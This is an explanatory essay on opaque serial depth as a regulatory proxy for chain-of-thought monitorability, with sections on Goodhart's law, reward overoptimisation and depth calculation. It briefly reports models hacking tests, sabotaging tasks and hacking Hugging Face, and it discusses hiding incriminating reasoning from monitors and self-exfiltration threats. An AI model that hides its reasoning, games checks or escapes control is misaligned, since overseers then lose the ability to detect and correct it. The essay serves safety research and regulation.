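# Goodhart's law and measurement problems in governing AI by proxies such as serial depth

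## What serial depth is and why it is proposed as a safety measure

Opaque serial depth is a measure of how much step-by-step computation an AI model can carry out before it has to produce something a person can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, defines it formally. People who oversee advanced AI systems, in companies or in government, want to know whether a system can reason at length in a form they cannot follow, because such a system might plan something harmful and leave no sign of the plan. Nobody can observe that ability directly, but an engineer can calculate a model's depth from its design before training starts.

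Regulation often relies on proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, the property that a rule or decision is about. Drink-driving laws, for instance, are meant to prevent impaired driving, but the police measure alcohol in the blood. Here the target is whether overseers can follow a model's reasoning, and serial depth is the proxy. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once people select or optimise for the proxy. Whether depth is a good proxy to begin with depends on how language models compute.

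### How a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token in the text so far and pass these lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer uses arithmetic to update the numbers, partly by drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. One trip up the stack is called a forward pass, and in a standard model it produces one new token. The model adds that token to the text and starts again from the bottom.

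A model can compare one word with a hundred thousand others in a single layer, because none of those comparisons depends on another. But the results of layer 30 are available only from layer 31 upwards, so in a model with 60 layers, a line of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the last can use at most 60 layers, however long the prompt is. Earlier tokens don't provide a way around this limit. Layer 31 at a later token can use what layer 30 produced at an earlier one, but this also moves the reasoning up one layer. Only the token the model outputs passes from the top layer back to the bottom.

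A forward pass is well suited to work that can be split up and done in parallel, but poorly suited to work in which each step depends on the one before. Counting the books in a library can be split up, because each helper can count one shelf and somebody can add up the totals. In a treasure hunt, each clue gives the location of the next, so forty clues take forty trips, and a crowd starting from the first clue would finish no sooner than one person.

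Models get past the limit by writing down intermediate results, which the next forward pass takes as input. The text a model produces while it works towards an answer is its chain of thought (CoT), which Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares to the working a person jots down during a hard maths problem. If the 60-layer model writes a thousand tokens, it can do up to 60,000 layers' worth of dependent work, with at most 60 layers between one written token and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems whose total serial depth is high, so that they can solve hard problems, but whose *opaque* serial depth, the longest stretch between readable points, is low.

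Latent reasoning is reasoning that stays in a model's internal activations and never becomes text. Every model does some of it in each forward pass, and some designs allow much more. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it emits a token, so a 60-layer stack run four times behaves like one of 240 layers. The appeal of looping is that it can reduce the computing power each prompt requires, as Fortune (2026) reported when news broke that OpenAI had used the technique in its Astra model. Other designs feed the model's final internal state straight back into the first layer, with no token in between. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says that if a model with one such design, Meta's COCONUT, took a thousand reasoning steps in this way, its opaque depth would be a thousand times that of a single forward pass.

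### Why hard tasks push reasoning into the text

Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can identify relevant features of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is about to cause harm. At present, much of it comes from the chain of thought. A monitor, usually a second AI system, reads what the model writes and flags anything suspicious so that the developer can block the action or investigate. Researchers have already caught models exploiting a flaw in a test or sabotaging a task because the models wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their chain of thought.

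*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for relying on this. The position paper, whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, gives two reasons why a chain of thought might be informative. The first is propensity, meaning that models tend to reason in text even when they could manage without it, though training could remove this tendency. The second is necessity, meaning that on some tasks a model cannot reach the answer without writing things down, so a monitor has something to read even if the model has lost that tendency.

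Serial depth bears on necessity, meaning whether a model has to write out its reasoning to complete a task. The most severe harms, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control without anyone noticing, appear to require sophisticated planning. Planning requires working memory, a place to store intermediate results and return to them. For any sufficiently long sequence of dependent steps, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as that memory, because information has no other path from late layers to early ones. A model that is planning something elaborate must therefore put at least part of the planning into text.

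Even if a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to understand the text, because the model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly do not do this, because models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which leaves them with a strong tendency to use words as people do. They combine the two claims into what they call the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. The first claim follows from the transformer architecture, while the second is an observation about how companies have trained models so far. They list several ways this could change, including heavier reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers), which does not specifically reward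 legible reasoning.

The paper also cautions that although some of the reasoning appears in the text, other relevant reasoning may not. A model could write out the innocent parts of a problem while handling the incriminating parts internally.

### The result from complexity theory

The claim that transformers need to write has a mathematical basis. Complexity theorists study computation using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each combine the outputs of earlier gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is also the time the computation takes if every gate fires as soon as its inputs are ready. Depth therefore measures how many steps must still happen in sequence even with unlimited parallelism, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues based their measure on it.

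A transformer with a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit of limited depth. Earlier work had shown that if such a transformer stores its numbers at finite precision and writes no chain of thought, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve when their gates can take any number of inputs and compute majority votes. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tightens the bound. If the transformer uses a fixed number of bits for each number, regardless of input length, it can solve only problems in AC⁰, a strictly smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. AC⁰ circuits cannot even tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

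The same paper proves, however, that a constant-depth transformer which writes a chain of thought of T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve, provided its internal lists grow only logarithmically with the length of the input. Roughly, the model can work out one gate per token and look back at the values it has already written, so depth is no longer a constraint because the text supplies it.

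One task the paper uses to test this is composing permutations, which is like working out where five people end up after swapping seats according to a long list of instructions. Helpers can do some of the work in parallel by merging neighbouring instructions in pairs and then merging the results, so 64 instructions take six rounds, but the number of rounds keeps growing with the list. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve, as is generally conjectured, then no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. Another task, iterated squaring, involves repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by another number. It is even harder to parallelise because there is no known general way to skip ahead. In the experiments, a chain of thought raised accuracy dramatically on both tasks, most of all for transformers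 with few layers.

The amount a model has to write also matters, because a few tokens give a monitor little to examine. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a model gains little when the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under the usual conjectures, it still cannot decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. The model becomes significantly more capable on sequential problems when the number of steps is proportional to the input's length. The theory therefore predicts that a model will have to write a substantial amount of text on the hardest serial tasks.

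These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A real model has a fixed size and takes inputs of bounded length, and the theorems do not establish at what point it runs out of layers or whether a given dangerous task lies beyond that point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues come closest to connecting the theorems to real models. If widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits cannot solve planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty. The researchers infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. This inference is reasonable, but it concerns the worst case. Many plans in practice are short or familiar, or resemble something in the training data closely enough that a model can recall them without working them out.

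### From a depth figure to safety

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026), Redwood Research asks AI companies to report the depth of their most capable models, with outside verification. When the reports about Astra alarmed safety researchers that month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, offered public reassurance by comparing Astra's depth with that of an older model.

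Serial depth is appealing partly because the alternatives are harder to use. Measuring monitorability directly requires choosing tasks and deciding how hard to push the model to hide its reasoning, and there is no agreed way to do either. Developers also can't run the test until they have paid to train the model. Reading a model's internal numbers directly would be better than any proxy, but Redwood Research judges that the methods are not mature enough to replace reading the chain of thought and will not be soon. A developer can calculate serial depth from just the model's design and training plan, and can disclose the figure without publishing the design.

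A rule that capped depth, or treated a low figure as grounds for confidence, would rest on a chain of inference:

architecture → depth figure → hidden reasoning ability → monitorability → safety

Each arrow can fail while the others hold, so each needs evidence of its own.

Calculating an architecture's serial depth requires deciding which points in the computation count as readable, because the count of opaque steps restarts at each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that "interpretable" has no precise technical definition and that the choice has a large effect on the result. This ambiguity leaves room for mis-specification, which means that a proxy misses its target even when nobody tries to exploit it. If the definition treats all ordinary tokens as readable, a model whose written reasoning has decayed into gibberish gets the same low figure as one that writes clear English. The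 ambiguity also leaves room for gaming, which means changing the measured value without the corresponding change in the target. A developer might translate a model's hidden numbers into strings of words and back between steps, so that the count restarts at every string while a human reader learns nothing. Redwood Research foresaw this trick and wrote its version of the measure to exclude it.

Serial depth is a less reliable guide to hidden reasoning ability than the theory might suggest. It limits the number of dependent steps in a forward pass, but a model may use those steps well or badly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a chain of thought. A company can therefore increase its models' hidden reasoning ability without changing their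 serial depth.

Suppose that depth does predict hidden reasoning. Redwood Research argues that this matters for safety because many of the tasks people fear, such as setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company that built it, involve developing and revising a specific strategy, which is serial work. A model with little capacity for hidden serial reasoning has to do that work in text. A model with a large capacity might still write down its intentions out of habit, though Redwood Research expects it to lose the habit more easily. Depth is only loosely related to whether a model's text reveals its intentions, since a deep model can be candid and a shallow one can write misleading text.

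A monitorable model can still be unsafe. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they point out that as people entrust AI systems with higher stakes, a damaging action may take very little thought. Someone also has to read the chains of thought for monitorability to help. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, and Hashim reports that many people argued closer monitoring of the chains of thought would have let OpenAI step in much sooner.

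## How a measure comes apart from what it stands for

A measure of serial depth may track hidden reasoning well today but stop tracking it once companies have a reason to care about the result. The same thing has happened to measures of money, crime and schooling, and people usually attribute it to Goodhart's law. That name now covers remarks by an economist, a psychologist and an anthropologist who were describing different problems.

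### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broader one, £M3, which also counted interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 for judging monetary conditions. It also used the research to argue for lifting direct controls on bank lending in 1971, because if the demand for money was predictable, it could use interest rates instead. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart recalls that the £M3 relationship broke down within a couple of years, while the one for M1 stayed stable. He attributes much of this to banks competing hard for deposits once the controls were gone. They offered such good rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money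 they had just borrowed, and £M3 grew far faster than incomes could explain.

Other countries had similar trouble, and the relationship that broke down most badly was almost always the one involving the measure the central bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that any statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. His remark was about a government trying to steer one quantity by means of another, where the relationship between the two could fail without anyone cheating.

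The psychologist Donald Campbell was more concerned with cheating. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's joke. Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples is the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force solves. Officers can raise it by recording complaints only after solving them, which corrupts the indicator. Pressure to raise the rate can also corrupt justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including some he probably had not committed.

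The version of Goodhart's law most people quote is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who studied the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she means the number people have to hit, not the property it stands for. Her example in *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is the upper second-class degree. The more universities expect every student to get one, the less it distinguishes between students. This could happen even if all the students had really learned more.

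Each of these problems could affect serial depth on its own. The link between depth and hidden reasoning might shift once companies design around it, as happened with £M3. Companies might distort the figure, or distort their engineering to suit it. Or every company might comply honestly and report a depth just under the limit, and the figure would then no longer help anyone tell which models are easier to monitor.

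### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can break the proxy's link to the target. In their basic setting, a regulator cannot observe the target and so permits anything that scores above some threshold on the proxy.

*Regressional* Goodhart operates whenever somebody selects on a proxy that contains any error. A high score is partly merit and partly luck, and selecting for the score selects for both. Write U for the proxy, V for the target and e for the error, so that U = V + e. Suppose that V and e are independent, average zero and follow normal (bell-curve) distributions. The best estimate of V for a given score is then a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of V and U divided by the variance of U. Because e is independent of V, the covariance is simply Var(V), while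 the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(e). This gives

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(e))

If the target and the error have equal variances, the slope is one half, so a score of 3 predicts a true value of 1.5. If the error has four times the variance of the target, the same score predicts only 0.6.

Suppose a company ranks a hundred model designs by serial depth and picks the shallowest, hoping to get the model least capable of hidden reasoning. Depth predicts that capability imperfectly, since models differ in how well they use their layers. The chosen model will probably be better at hidden reasoning than its rank suggests, even if everyone involved is honest.

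Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, describes it as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. Both claims can be true because the gap is always there, but anyone who knows the two variances can predict it and discount the score accordingly. A higher score still predicts a higher true value, so the top scorer remains the best choice. Regression may also explain some of what Goodhart saw, since each central bank chose the measure with the most stable record, and a record that good is partly luck.

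*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. People may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, such as a straight line to a gentle curve, or the relationship itself may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit, so a forecast of storm damage based on its readings works except in severe storms. With serial depth, researchers might find that among transformers with 30 to 120 layers, fewer layers mean less hidden reasoning. A company that cut its next model to eight layers would probably have to make each layer far wider to keep the model useful, and the earlier finding would be poor evidence about how a model of that shape reasons.

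*Causal* Goodhart can arise only when a regulator changes a model to move its score, rather than selecting among existing models. If the proxy and the target are correlated only because they share a cause, changing the proxy directly does not affect the target. Suppose older models are both shallower and worse at hidden reasoning, mainly because their developers had smaller budgets for everything. A rule that forces a new model to be equally shallow does not give it the old models' weaker training, so it may do much more with the same number of layers. A regulator can detect this in advance by varying depth while keeping the training the same and seeing whether hidden reasoning changes.

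*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party who has a different goal from the regulator and knows which proxy the regulator uses. In a familiar but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. A depth limit could fail in this way without any fraud. A company under such a limit will look for the most capable design that complies. Hidden reasoning makes a model more capable, so this search favours designs that get the most hidden reasoning out of each permitted layer. Models would vary in how much hidden reasoning they do per layer even without the rule, but under it companies will mostly choose to build those that do more than average. Depth will then consistently underestimate hidden reasoning, which is the dangerous kind of error.

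Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this behaviour shows why it is hard to spot. The quantity the company selects on can be uncorrelated with its goal across all possible designs, but correlated with it among the designs that pass the regulator's test. An auditor who looked at the whole range of designs would see nothing suspicious.

A badly worded legal definition can miss its target without any of these mechanisms.

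### When a few errors are enormous

Under the regression formula, a better score always predicts a better result, but this depends on the shape of the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Fortunes are heavy-tailed, unlike heights. Two strangers with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall, but if they have a combined fortune of a billion pounds, one is probably very rich and the other ordinary.

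A proxy score is the sum of the target and the error. If only the error has a heavy tail, an extreme score almost always means an extreme error and an ordinary target. The table below shows this for a target with variance 1 and two kinds of error, both with variance 3. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
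|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

At a score of 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is the more informative of the two, so a trial on ordinary cases could easily favour it. It fails only when somebody optimises strongly for a high score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold on the proxy rises without limit, the expected value of the target among the selected cases falls back to its average over all cases. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, the expected value of the target rises without limit, provided the target has no upper bound.

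A heavy tail can therefore make selection useless, and it can also make it harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the useless case the weak law and the harmful case the strong law, and prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Real proxies often violate the convenient assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect if both have light tails. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, over-optimisation can still occur.

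Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in how companies train language models. Developers often train a model to earn a high score from a reward model, a second system that predicts which answers people prefer. They also penalise the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, and measure the drift as KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They hope the reward model's errors stay small near the starting point. This can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed. A model could behave as before almost all the time and, with a tiny probability c/t, produce an output that earns an extremely high reward of t or more. This adds at least about c to the average reward, however large c is, while the KL divergence, and with it the penalty, shrinks towards zero as t grows.

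Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best example they found 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only 0.026 while requiring about 13 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for that much divergence. So this failure does not seem to be the problem with reward models of that kind. They warn, however, that future rewards may have heavier tails, and they suggest a bounded reward as a remedy.

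Errors in estimating serial depth could plausibly be heavy-tailed. Misjudging how well a model uses its layers might throw off an estimate of its hidden reasoning by a modest factor, but wrongly counting the internal steps of a design like Meta's COCONUT as readable could understate its opaque depth a thousandfold. If a regulator then looked for capable models with unusually low depth estimates, models with errors this large would be heavily over-represented among them.

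### Effort on what nobody measures

A proxy can also stay perfectly accurate and still do harm, because it covers only part of what matters. The standard account is *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). In their model, an employer pays a worker to do several tasks but can measure the results of only some. The worker divides their effort according to what each task brings them and how hard it is. The outcome depends on whether the tasks compete, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other harder.

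A simplified version fits in a line. Let x be effort on the measured task, y effort on the unmeasured one, b the bonus for each unit of x, and k the strength of the competition between them. The worker cares somewhat about both tasks even without a bonus, and chooses x and y to maximise

(1 + b)x + y − ½x² − ½y² − kxy

Effort on the unmeasured task is y = (1 − k − kb) / (1 − k²), which falls as the bonus b rises if k is between 0 and 1. With k = ½ and no bonus, the worker puts 0.67 into each task. A bonus of ½ doubles the measured effort, x, to 1.33 and halves the unmeasured effort to 0.33. A bonus of 1 reduces the unmeasured effort to zero. If k is zero, the bonus does not affect y. If k is negative, so that the tasks help each other, rewarding x also increases y.

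The full model also includes measurement noise, which makes bonus pay risky for the worker. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the right choice even when good, objective measures exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. Campbell had described a real case of the problem in an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help.

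An AI company that has to lower its depth figure might take engineers away from checking whether its models' written reasoning is honest. With a fixed safety budget, the two tasks would compete, as in the case where k is positive. But if a shallower model puts more of its reasoning into text, each hour spent checking that text becomes more productive, and the company might do more checking. The theory does not determine which effect is larger, and the answer could differ between companies.

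### What happens as pressure increases

Training against reward models lets researchers measure how a proxy fails as optimisation pressure on it rises. Nobody can observe the target, which is what people would really prefer, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an artificial one in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A fixed "gold" reward model replaced human judges and labelled pairs of answers with its preferences. The researchers trained proxy reward models on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimisation.

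They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the developer retrains the language model to earn a higher proxy score. For both, the researchers measured pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score R followed simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

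reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data used to train it. Both curves rise and then fall, so optimising the proxy improves the target up to the peak and makes it worse after that. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

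Gao and colleagues cautioned that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the experiment did not capture adversarial Goodhart, and the curves might not hold for more capable systems. Models have become far more capable since, so it is unsafe to extrapolate from the 2022 curves. Another limitation is that the experiment used the gold model as a stand-in for people.

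Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements replacing the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Training on the chain of thought creates a similar problem for anyone who monitors it.

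The newest result links the safe amount of pressure to the amount of evidence behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in the true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it held up with noisy labels and under different methods of optimisation.

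Intuitively, the logarithm arises because an optimiser can do no better than find the best answer among those it has evidence about, and the best of N draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log N. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. A developer that sets K well below log M gives up improvement that the data could support, while setting it well above risks optimising the proxy's errors.

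The formula does not apply to serial depth, but the reasoning behind it does. The equivalent of preference data would be a set of models in which researchers have measured both depth and hidden reasoning. Far fewer such models exist than preference labels, so the evidence can support only moderate pressure on the measure.

### When a proxy survives

Taken literally, Strathern's sentence is too strong. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was a useful target for a good part of the curve, and a proxy with light-tailed, independent error can stay useful under any amount of optimisation pressure. Campbell himself thought the American census and cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, even though the government used the index in its decisions. Strathern's sentence is closer to the truth when pressure is unlimited and the optimiser can choose freely. Aouad and colleagues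 cite a 2022 result that a non-trivial proxy is "unhackable" only if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward, and few real proxies could meet that standard.

A proxy's reliability depends mostly on whether the easiest way to improve it also improves the target. A driver who wants a lower blood alcohol reading has to drink less or wait longer, and either makes the driver safer. A company can lower its model's measured serial depth by removing loops, which shortens the longest hidden chain of steps, or by relabelling hidden steps as readable, which is much easier but leaves the chain just as long.

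The error also has to stay small across the range that people can reach. Capping the reward helps, because a company that gets no further credit below a certain depth has no reason to pursue extremely low figures. But companies will then bunch just below that depth, and the figure will no longer distinguish between them. The regulator needs to keep testing the proxy against the target as designs change, since a relationship that held for last year's models is weak evidence about models built to satisfy the rule.

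The people being measured must not control the measure's error either. In a school programme in Texarkana, contractors earned more when their pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the pupils the answers to specific test questions. An outside evaluator discovered this. An independent assessor could detect similar gaming of serial depth, and adding a second measure whose errors have different causes would make it harder to game both at once. Somebody also has to look after whatever the proxy leaves out, unless improving the proxy improves that too.

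The pressure to distort a measure also depends on the stakes. A company that only has to report its model's serial depth has less reason to distort the figure than one that would lose the right to sell the model because of it. Campbell saw this difference in Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He attributed this to the jobs, money and power that depended on the votes.

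## How serial depth is calculated and how far the figure can be trusted

To check whether a company has distorted its depth figure, an outsider has to know how the company calculated it. The simplest method would be to count layers, but engineers have no fixed definition of a layer. Many models, for example, rescale their numbers before and after each main operation, and engineers could count each rescaling as a separate layer or not. An attention layer, in which a token draws on earlier tokens, also involves a longer chain of arithmetic than a simple layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid these problems by breaking the whole model into elementary operations and counting those.

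### Circuit depth

The calculation of serial depth treats a model as a circuit whose wires carry numbers. A gate may combine two numbers by an associative operation (one where the grouping makes no difference), such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. It may instead apply a piecewise analytic function (roughly, a smooth formula or several joined together) to a single number. All numbers have the same fixed precision.

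Different circuits can compute the same thing at very different depths. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, and then adding the totals in pairs, takes three rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs as the model:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of ( max over paths P in C of Length(P) )

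Here f is the function the model computes. The maximum is the length of the longest path within one circuit, and the minimum is the smallest such length across circuits. The result does not depend on how a programmer wrote the code.

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is polynomial in the model's number of parameters (its learned numbers), meaning no larger than some fixed power of that number. This limit excludes lookup tables, which are circuits that store the right output for every possible input and find the matching entry. With n inputs, a lookup table has a depth of about n but a size that grows exponentially with n. If the definition allowed lookup tables, a model that went through a million hidden steps on a short input could receive a low score, because a shallow circuit could look up the same answers.

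The limit makes little difference for current transformers, because n, the length of the text multiplied by the width of the model, is far greater than their depth. It could matter for future designs with very long hidden chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that the limit might not exclude all unnatural circuits. They suggest that anyone using the measure for real decisions should consider only circuits that experts judge reasonable.

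Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, since this would mean ruling out every shallower one. But any circuit that computes the same function as the model gives an upper bound on its depth, and the model's own code describes one such circuit. All the depth figures below are upper bounds. A low figure therefore shows that the model's depth is low, but a high one may only mean that nobody has looked hard for a shallower circuit.

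*Opaque* depth is the length of the longest path between one readable point and the next. If every written token counts as readable, that path stays within a single forward pass.

### Counting the steps

The algorithm starts at a readable point and traces back through the operations that produced it until it reaches another readable point. At each operation, it adds that operation's own depth to the largest depth among the operations that feed into it. Because a gate accepts at most two numbers, combining n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

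Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
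- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This bound grows much more slowly than the network's width. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum over those units takes 10 steps instead of 2, and the total rises to 25, while the number of multiplications between the hidden layers rises from 16 to more than a million.

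The same method works on real language models. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google. The smallest of the four that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, with about a billion parameters, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens, and each of these layers has a depth of 169. In the other four, attention covers the whole text, and the depth is 151 + 2 log₂ S, where S is the number of tokens. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, log₂ S is 15, so each of these layers has a depth of 181. Looking up the input token and producing the output add another 48:

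22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490

Rescaling numbers accounts for 82 of the 169 steps in a short-window layer, even though it mostly just keeps the arithmetic stable. The total is therefore sensitive to how cleverly an analyst handles rescaling.

The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the calculations from the models' code, but checking a count like this still takes several hours. They therefore also published a calculator that works directly on models written in JAX, a Google programming library, and takes a few seconds.

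| Model | Depth by hand | Depth by calculator | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 | 27% |

The calculator's figures are higher because it follows the code literally and misses shortcuts. Suppose a unit multiplies six inputs by weights, adds the products and then adds a constant. The calculator counts one step for the multiplications, three for the sum and one for the constant, which makes 5. A person would notice that the constant can be included in the sum as a seventh number. Adding seven numbers still takes three steps, so the total is 4. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the 28% difference worth accepting for the speed, and they point out that hand counts are more prone to error.

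They also used the calculator to study a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Their example had 91 billion parameters, with about 11 billion active for each token, and scored 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They infer that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth than ordinary ones. This is plausible, because experts run in parallel and adding more of them adds few sequential steps. But the comparison is loose, because their example had only 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, so the number of layers alone accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap.

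### How depth grows in different designs

Calculating serial depth exactly requires a finished design, but the general form of an architecture is enough to show how its depth will grow. In the table, L is the number of layers, d the width of the model (how many numbers it keeps for each token), S the number of tokens and K the number of latent reasoning steps. The right-hand column uses 60 layers, a width of 8,192, a text of 131,072 tokens and 10,000 latent steps. The formulas omit constant factors, so only the relative sizes of the values in that column are meaningful.

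| Architecture | Opaque depth grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L(log S + log d) | 1,800 |
| Recurrent network | (L + S) log d | 1.7 million |
| Latent chain of thought | L × K(log S + log d) | 18 million |

In a standard transformer, a longer text increases serial depth only because attention has more numbers to add up. Doubling the text's length adds about one step to each sum.

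A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so a hidden path can run along the text as well as up through the layers, and its length grows in proportion to the number of tokens. With a latent chain of thought, as in Meta's COCONUT, the path returns from the top layer to the bottom at every step and passes through all the layers again. The table assumes that people cannot read the latent states. If they could, the serial depth would be the same as a standard transformer's. Whether the states count as readable depends on the definition used, which the calculation cannot settle.

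### Redwood Research's counting rules

NLS depth, Redwood Research's version of the measure, has its own standard for readable steps and also changes the rules for circuits. A gate may be any function that takes two 32-bit values and returns one, because Redwood Research sees no good reason to permit addition and multiplication while forbidding other operations on two numbers. A circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. This fixed limit replaces the polynomial one, which describes how circuits grow across a family of ever larger networks and has no clear meaning for a single model. The new limit is probably about a million times more than current frontier models need, but far too small for a lookup table.

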